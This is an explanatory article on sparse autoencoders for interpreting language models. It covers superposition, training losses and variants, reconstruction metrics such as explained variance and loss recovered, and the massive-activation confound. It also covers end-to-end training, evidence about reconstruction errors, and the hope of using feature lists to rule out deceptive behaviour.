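# What evaluations of sparse autoencoders show about the features they find in language models

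## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it hoped to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could recognise, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the whole list describes what the language model represents. Anthropic, OpenAI and several smaller groups took up the method for language models from 2023, and by mid-2024 they had applied it to commercial systems. Researchers have since tested in many ways whether the directions match the concepts people assign to them.

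### Activations, neurons and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Much of the work on SAEs concerns the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector is 512 numbers long. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose individual units are the model's neurons.

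Reading an activation one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply word embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, which would give different coordinates but leave the model's behavior the same.

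The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model stores a concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Under the hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which causes some interference between features.

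Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in networks small enough to understand completely. They created five artificial features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and weighted them differently in the training loss. The network had to compress the five numbers into two, by $h = Wx$, and then recover them, by $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias $b$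 followed by the ReLU can remove a false reading of that size, and because the features rarely occur together, the errors seldom add up.

Extending this result to real language models is an inference. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would generalise, and their case for relevance rests mostly on resemblance (real networks, like some of the toy ones, have clean and polysemantic neurons side by side in one layer). A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that superposition is present. Bricken and colleagues trained models whose activations were so sparse that superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the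 time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two options, which lowers the loss to about 0.7, so training favours mixing the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions other causes unrelated to a shortage of dimensions, including noise.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations really are sparse sums of hidden directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap, approximate way to solve it. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the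 basic version as follows:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The matching row of $W_{enc}$ is the pattern that activates it, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{dec}$ together form the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width, usually many times the number of entries in $x$. The loss combines the squared error, which encourages faithful reconstruction, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' values, which encourages using few of them. The average number of latents active on a token is the L0. Training could lower the penalty without using fewer latents by making $z$ tiny and the decoder columns huge. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders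 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length 1.

In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, all biases are zero, and λ is 0.4.

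Suppose the model holds one feature, pointing along d2 with strength 2, so that x = (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into z = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d2, which is exactly x. The loss is 0 for the error plus 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the penalty. Because the three directions sum to zero, the codes (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) would also rebuild x exactly, and only the penalty term is lower for the code with one active latent. But the penalty also means that lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.8 reduces the loss, since it adds 0.04 to the squared error and takes 0.08 off the penalty. Training therefore tends to understate how strongly a feature is present.

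Now let two features be present, d1 at strength 2 and d2 at strength 1, so that x = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code is z = (1.5, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the loss is 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35. The true answer, (2, 1, 0), has no error and a loss of 1.2, but this encoder cannot produce it with one multiplication and a ReLU. Latent 2 is 0 although its feature is present. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use stronger algorithms, partly because a very powerful search might find structure that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

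Several variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity, or add structure to the dictionary:

- L1, the original method, adds the penalty on the sum of latent values shown above.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This needs no penalty, avoids the shrinkage in the worked example, and lets the researcher choose L0 directly.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged.
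- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes the innermost latents towards general concepts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. All the SAE variants optimise some mixture of reconstruction and sparsity, though neither is the ultimate goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole activation space, but would have no structure worth studying. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to judge whether an SAE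 was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find a satisfactory one.

### Latents and features

A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, while a feature is a concept or variable that the language model itself represents. Cunningham and colleagues use one symbol for the unknown "ground truth" directions in the network and another for the directions in the learned dictionary, and they state the goal as finding, for every network feature, a dictionary direction approximately equal to it. Much of the literature is less careful about this distinction. The Anthropic papers, for example, call the SAE's hidden units "features", which makes it easy to assume that the units match the model's features without testing whether they do. Gao and colleagues' term, "latent", is safer because it doesn't imply a match.

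"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but under that definition a blend of "cat" and "car" is as much a feature as "cat" is. The second is any property that humans understand, but this excludes anything a model might discover, in chemistry for example, that nobody understands yet. They prefer the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no position, but they interpret the recurrence of similar latents across different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

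### Linear probes, k-sparse probes and AUROC

Checking whether a latent matches a concept requires an independent way to identify the concept, and the standard tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations $x$ from texts with known labels, for example French and not French, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because an SAE is trained without labels, it may also find concepts that the researcher didn't think to look for, which a probe cannot do.

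A k-sparse probe combines the two tools by training a linear classifier that may use only k of the SAE's latents. When k is 1, it tests whether any single latent is already a good detector for the concept. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitting a small classifier to every latent and keeping the best one for each task. They note that the test's main weakness is its strong assumptions about which features a model would naturally have.

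Researchers usually score such classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two French texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other texts score 0.5 and 0.1, the French text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no.

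An accurate probe does not prove that the model has the corresponding feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that has a dog-head detector in one layer and only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A linear probe on the earlier layer will still find an accurate "dog detector" by adding those parts together. Similarly, a latent's high AUROC does not prove that the model has the corresponding feature.

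### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Toy Models of Superposition* listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models that lack it, find the overlapping directions afterwards, or do some of both. Anthropic's team tried the first and gave it up for the reason the four-feature example shows. Meanwhile, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working elsewhere, had begun work on the second with a 2022 report on the AI Alignment Forum. Two papers followed within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

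Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored each latent with a method from OpenAI, now known as automatic interpretability. A language model reads texts on which the latent fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict the latent's values on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. On average, latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the final layer. The scores were also not high in absolute terms. For example, the first five latents in one layer-1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

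They also ran a causal test on sentences in which the model must work out who received something ("Alice gave a snack to ..."). They swapped in the latent values from a sentence with a different name and measured how the model's prediction changed. They needed to edit fewer latents than PCA components to produce a given change. This is better evidence than a description score because it concerns what the model does, though only on one simple task that researchers had already studied closely.

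Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. They claimed that a typical latent is much easier to interpret than a typical neuron. A one-layer model is a very easy subject, and they regarded the project as a demonstration.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. People had worried that the method would not work on a model this large. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Some latents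 were abstract, including one that fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the SAE on text alone. Others seemed to track security holes in code, deception, flattery, or discussion of biological weapons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, around 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The paper also warned against reading too much into the existence of a latent for deception, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Soon afterwards, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead, which suggests that dead latents were largely a training defect. At that point it was reasonable to think the remaining obstacles were engineering problems.

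### The hope of enumerative safety

The people who developed SAEs hoped to use them to rule out dangerous behaviour in language models. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing cannot give that confidence, because it covers only the inputs someone tried. They proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features", the units of a network's computation. A full list would make it possible to make universal claims about the network, and it would include dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Cunningham and colleagues call this goal enumerative safety, meaning a complete, humanly understandable list of a model's features that would let someone guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour.

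Showing that a model has no feature for "deceptive behaviour" is not a workable safety argument because, as Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote, any model that represents the world well will have to represent deception. They would like to make a subtler claim, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). The safety argument would therefore start with a list of features but would also need an account of how they connect.

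Superposition makes it hard to list all of a network's features. Without it, each feature would have its own neuron, so one could find the features by listing the neurons. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the value of this research for safety depended on the question of superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, he describes the route from a complete set of features to a safety claim as vague and highly speculative, and gives the wider research direction a "significant chance of not working". The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a plan to check every feature implies a strong hypothesis about how networks represent things, and that the strong form of this hypothesis is probably untrue.

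For SAEs to deliver enumerative safety, four claims would have to hold, and each is open to testing.

The first claim is that the dictionary is complete, meaning that every feature of the model has a latent and the reconstruction misses nothing important in the activation. Elhage and colleagues recognized early that we can count neurons but don't know in advance how many features an overcomplete dictionary should contain. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and variance is only one of several measures of what a reconstruction loses.

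Claim 2 is that the latents are what the model uses in its computation. An SAE's training depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them, so a latent could follow a regularity in the text that plays no part in that computation. Interventions like the one on the "Alice gave a snack to" sentences help test this claim, as do comparisons with networks or dictionaries that contain nothing learned.

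The third claim is that the set of features is unique. Training again, or training a dictionary of a different size, should produce the same basic units, which researchers call canonical units. If it doesn't, then even when one dictionary shows nothing worrying, another dictionary for the same model might.

The fourth claim is that the dictionary is useful in practice. It should help people do things like detect harmful requests or change a model's behaviour better than they could with a linear probe or another simple tool. An incomplete dictionary might well pass this test. SAEs would then be worth using for particular jobs even if nobody could rely on them to certify that a model is safe.

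## How much of a model's performance is lost when the reconstruction replaces the activation?

An SAE's dictionary can be complete only if its reconstructions keep everything the model uses from the original activations. Researchers check this either by measuring how far the reconstructions are from the originals, or by replacing the activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. The two checks can disagree, and some common ways of reporting them make SAEs look better than they are.

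### Explained variance and the substitution test

Researchers usually express the distance between the two as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over many tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An SAE that returned the average activation every time would have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would have an FVU of 0. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

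FVU depends only on the size of the errors. In the worked example with two features, the SAE dropped one of them completely, and if the average activation is zero, its FVU on that token is 0.75/3 = 0.25. That number gives no hint of whether later layers needed the missing feature. The substitution test addresses this by using the model itself as the judge:

1. Run the model normally on text that the SAE did not see in training, and record the probability it gives to every possible next token.
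2. Run it again on the same text up to the chosen layer, and pass the activation $x$ through the SAE to get $\hat{x}$.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.
4. Compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones, and average the difference over many tokens.

One way to make the comparison is by cross-entropy loss, the quantity language models train to minimise. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. The cost of the substitution is the rise in this loss. The other way is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, including those of tokens that did not come next. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ the probability after the swap, then

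$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the intact model gives 60% to "mat", 30% to "sofa" and 10% to "roof", and with the reconstruction in place it gives 50%, 30% and 20%. If the next word is "mat", the loss rises by 0.18. If the next word is "roof", the loss falls by 0.69, so the model scores better despite the damage. The KL divergence weights these changes by the intact model's probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.04. Because it is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical, it is the better measure of whether the model's behavior has changed. Averaged over a lot of text, the two measures tend to rise and fall together, and most papers report the rise in cross-entropy.

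### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.3 nats means little to most readers. Several early papers therefore compared it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether, that is, replacing it with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 when it is intact, 12.0 when the activation is deleted, and 2.3 when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The score is (12.0 − 2.3)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 97%, which makes the reconstruction seem like a nearly perfect copy.

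Almost any reconstruction is a large improvement on deleting the residual stream at some layer, which removes everything the earlier layers computed. The loss of 12.0 after deletion is worse than the 10.8 that a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. A reconstruction that raised the loss from 2.0 to 5.0 would still score 70%, although the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 14% to under 1%. The score also depends on how much the deletion raises the loss. If the loss after deletion were 4.0 instead of 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.3 would score 85% instead of 97%.

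Gao and colleagues made this objection in 2024 and proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute (the computation used in the main phase of training) would produce a model with the same loss. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a much weaker model. If a family of models needs ten times as much compute to get from a loss of 2.3 to a loss of 2.0, then the SAE with the 97% score reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute.

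The two measures can give very different impressions of the same SAE. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents had a loss-recovered score of 98.2% on GPT-4, but the resulting loss was that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, lists this drop in performance, equivalent to training with "roughly 10x less compute", among the method's limitations.

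The compute yardstick seems clearly better to us readers of such scores than loss recovered, but it has drawbacks.

Comparing the loss with that of smaller models requires a family of models of different sizes with the same design and training. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, but outsiders usually lack one for the model they study. Two models with the same loss may fail at different things, so the figure does not mean that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted behaves like any particular smaller model. The figure is also for only one SAE at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and the team did not have the resources to train that SAE to convergence.

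### What larger dictionaries gain

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error shrinks as SAEs grow. Their measure is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean, which is an FVU, though they first rescale every activation to length 1. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The exponent is small. Ten times as much compute cuts the second term by about 18%, and halving it takes almost 4,000 times as much. The 0.09 is an error that the formula predicts would remain with unlimited compute.

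A second fit covers SAEs trained to convergence, with n latents of which k are active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Only the first term depends on the width n. Doubling the width cuts that term by about 11% when k is 32 and by about 18% when k is 512. The second term is a floor that remains at any width, about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. Both floors are extrapolated from curves, so their exact values are not very reliable. But the fits were substantially better with a floor than without one, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, which is very hard for a dictionary to capture.

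Two further results suggest that scale alone would not produce a complete dictionary. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. Part of the drop in error from widening a dictionary is also automatic, because choosing k latents from a longer list allows more possible codes.

The squared error was a decent guide to the substitution test, within limits. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the rise in cross-entropy followed a power law in the squared error, so a given percentage cut in the squared error came with a constant percentage cut in the rise. The relation differed by type of SAE, and at the same squared error, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than ReLU SAEs did. It also did not hold when the team allowed a trained TopK SAE more active latents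 than in training. The squared error became much worse, while the model's predictions suffered less.

They also tried a stricter substitution test, in which the reconstruction may use only what a description of each latent predicts. An automatic procedure described each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. They used these patterns to guess each latent's value, decoded the guesses, and inserted the result into GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The model still performed better than a baseline that uses only which token tends to follow which. That baseline is weak, but the patterns were very simple, so some of the lost performance must come from them and not from the SAE.

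### One direction with most of the variance

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each. If one direction has nearly all the variance, the FVU mostly measures how well the SAE rebuilds that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in many widely used models. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. The cause is massive activations, enormous values that early layers write into a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Earlier research connected them with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

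The size of the distortion follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Any reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is therefore close to zero, and dividing through gives

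$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor, and the ratios they measured agreed with it to within 0.2%. The factor depends on the model and the layer, not on the quality of the SAE, provided the SAE reconstructs PC1 accurately.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for a fraction $w_1 = 0.99888$ of the activation variance. The SAE's total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.00037, which a paper would report as 99.96% of variance explained. Multiplying this FVU by $1/(1 - w_1)$, or roughly 890, gives 0.33, so the SAE failed to reconstruct about a third of the variance outside PC1.

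| Model | Variance on PC1 | Variance explained, total | Variance explained outside PC1 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

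The table, from Delisle and Tan, shows that the usual total score is misleading when comparing models. Qwen's SAE has the best total score and the worst score outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B's has the worst total score, yet inserting it does about as little damage as inserting any of the others. These SAEs were small (four latents for each number in the activation, 64 active per token, 5 million tokens of training data), and larger ones would probably miss less, but the dominance factor would stay the same.

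Not every published score has this problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, three public collections of SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU. Preprocessing explains much of this. OpenAI rescaled each activation to length 1, which shrinks the massive ones, and the same GPT-2 dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals. For Qwen Scope, a newer collection, the typical ratio was 98.8, but its developers had removed extreme activations from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also removed them, about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Researchers who report explained variance therefore need to state which activations it covers and how they scaled them.

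### Why different runs rebuild that direction from different latents

PC1 also affects which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by setting each one to zero in the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, the latents ranked highest this way were less likely than random ones to reappear when the SAE was trained again from different random starting values. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

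This happens because a single direction has many sparse descriptions. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (10, 0, 0). A latent pointing along PC1 can rebuild it with a value of 10. Two latents at 60 degrees to PC1, (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), can also rebuild it with a value of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. So can (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). TopK training limits only the number of active latents, so all of these solutions have the same loss, and the random starting values determine which one an SAE learns. Latents from different tilted pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.25, so an SAE that learned one pair would have no match in an SAE that learned the other.

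The same arithmetic explains why such latents look important. Removing one latent of a tilted pair leaves (5, 8.7, 0) or its mirror image, whose squared distance from the original is 25 + 75 = 100. That is as large as the error from removing both latents, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1, where the reconstruction had no error before. The loss rises because the two latents no longer cancel outside PC1, so the increase is weak evidence that the removed latent stands for anything.

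To test this account, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents had a match without any correction. They also added a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, as in the original L1 method. In the example above, the tilted pair needs a total value of 20 and the aligned latent only 10, so the penalty should favour the aligned one. With the penalty, the share of matched latents in GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

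The two-latent example doesn't fully explain how the penalty works. It suggests that the penalty replaces tilted latents with aligned ones, which should make tilted latents rare, but their number in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Different runs now mostly found the same tilted latents, so the penalty clearly makes the solution more reproducible.

A simpler repair is to subtract each activation's PC1 component before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction that is passed to the model. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than ordinary ones, this raised the matched share of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The reconstructions improved too, because on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B partly point along PC1. For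 Qwen, the error outside PC1 fell by 34% and the rise in loss fell from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the rise in loss fell by 11% or less. The repaired SAE also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but most of the improvement remained when it was given one fewer latent to compensate.

Leaving the latents that partly point along PC1 out of the ranking gives much of the benefit without retraining an existing SAE, and it removes at most 4% of the latents. Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they never succeeded with the standard ranking, but succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively with the corrected one. These rates are still low, and on Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 matters less, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

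This result applies only to the top of the ranking. Removing PC1 hardly changed reproducibility in the dictionary as a whole, where between 44% and 68% of latents had a match. It also didn't make concepts easier to detect from the latents, as the average difference in accuracy was less than one percentage point for every model. The result also depends on how latents are ranked. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's value with another of its typical non-zero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match even without removing PC1, though only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Still, anyone who used zeroing to pick the most important latents of an affected model probably picked mostly latents that arose by chance in training.

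### Training on the model's predictions

Squared error may be a poor guide to what the model needs, so *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) made the substitution test part of training. Its end-to-end SAE replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the language model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, and keeps the usual sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed.

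On GPT-2 small, with the same number of active latents per token (L0), the end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% as much as a standard SAE did. In the middle of the network, keeping the rise in loss at about 0.145 took 69 active latents per token with a standard SAE and 28 with the end-to-end SAE. Widening the dictionary or doubling the training data did not noticeably help the standard SAE. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs use part of their capacity for regularities in the data that matter little for the model's predictions.

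The end-to-end SAE reached the right predictions, but its reconstructions led to activations in every later layer that were much further from the original ones than a standard SAE's were. Two runs with different random starting values also learned quite different latents. Apparently, an SAE can use the later layers in many ways that produce the correct output, and nothing forces it to match the way the intact model uses them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret the latents as the model's own features.

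Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an added penalty on the squared error at all later layers. It needed 37 active latents for a slightly smaller rise in loss (0.125), and it kept the model's later-layer activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE did. Its latents were similar from run to run, and automatic descriptions of them scored at least as well as those for the standard SAE. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, which is one reason the method did not become standard.

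In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got a similar improvement with less compute by training SAEs on squared error as usual and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. Other small corrections also helped, but their gains overlapped when he combined them, which suggests that they all fix the same simple error. If so, a good part of the rise in loss comes from a slight miscalibration, and the substitution test overstates how many features a standard SAE lacks.

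A smaller rise in loss did not reliably make the latents more useful. Karvonen tested the finetuned SAEs on SAEBench, a suite that measures how well latents serve particular tasks. For ReLU SAEs, single latents became better at detecting known concepts, but the SAEs became worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier. The results for other SAEs and tests were also mixed.

The measure can improve without any change to the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept a trained SAE fixed and made small adjustments to the language model around it, so that the model's predictions with the SAE inserted came closer to the original ones. This removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss across the SAEs they tried. The rise in loss therefore depends on how sensitive the later layers are to the reconstruction's errors, as well as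 on which directions the dictionary contains.

Chen and colleagues also inserted SAEs at several layers at once, as anyone tracing a computation through the network would want to do, and the errors compounded. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-entropy was 3.55 with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven, at which point the model is close to useless. Adjusting the model reduced these figures to 2.45 and 2.78. But the latents then describe the adjusted model, so a safety claim about the original would need a separate argument that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

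## What is in the part of the activation that the autoencoder leaves out?

Explained variance and the rise in loss measure the size of an SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, but whether a dictionary can be complete also depends on what the error contains. If the error is noise that has no effect on later layers, a dictionary could be complete despite it. If it consists of features that have no latent yet, a wider dictionary should capture them. But some of it may be structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot express, and a wider dictionary would not capture that.

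### Comparing the error with random noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested the noise explanation on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the activation, and compared how much the model's predictions changed. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer.

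Gurnee checked separately whether the shrinkage produced by the sparsity penalty caused the gap, and found that it did not. A gap of about the same size remained when he replaced the activation of a single token, so errors adding up over a text do not fully explain it either. The gap varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random point and many others doing far more. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, reconstructions did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random points. Gurnee took the residual-stream result as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents.

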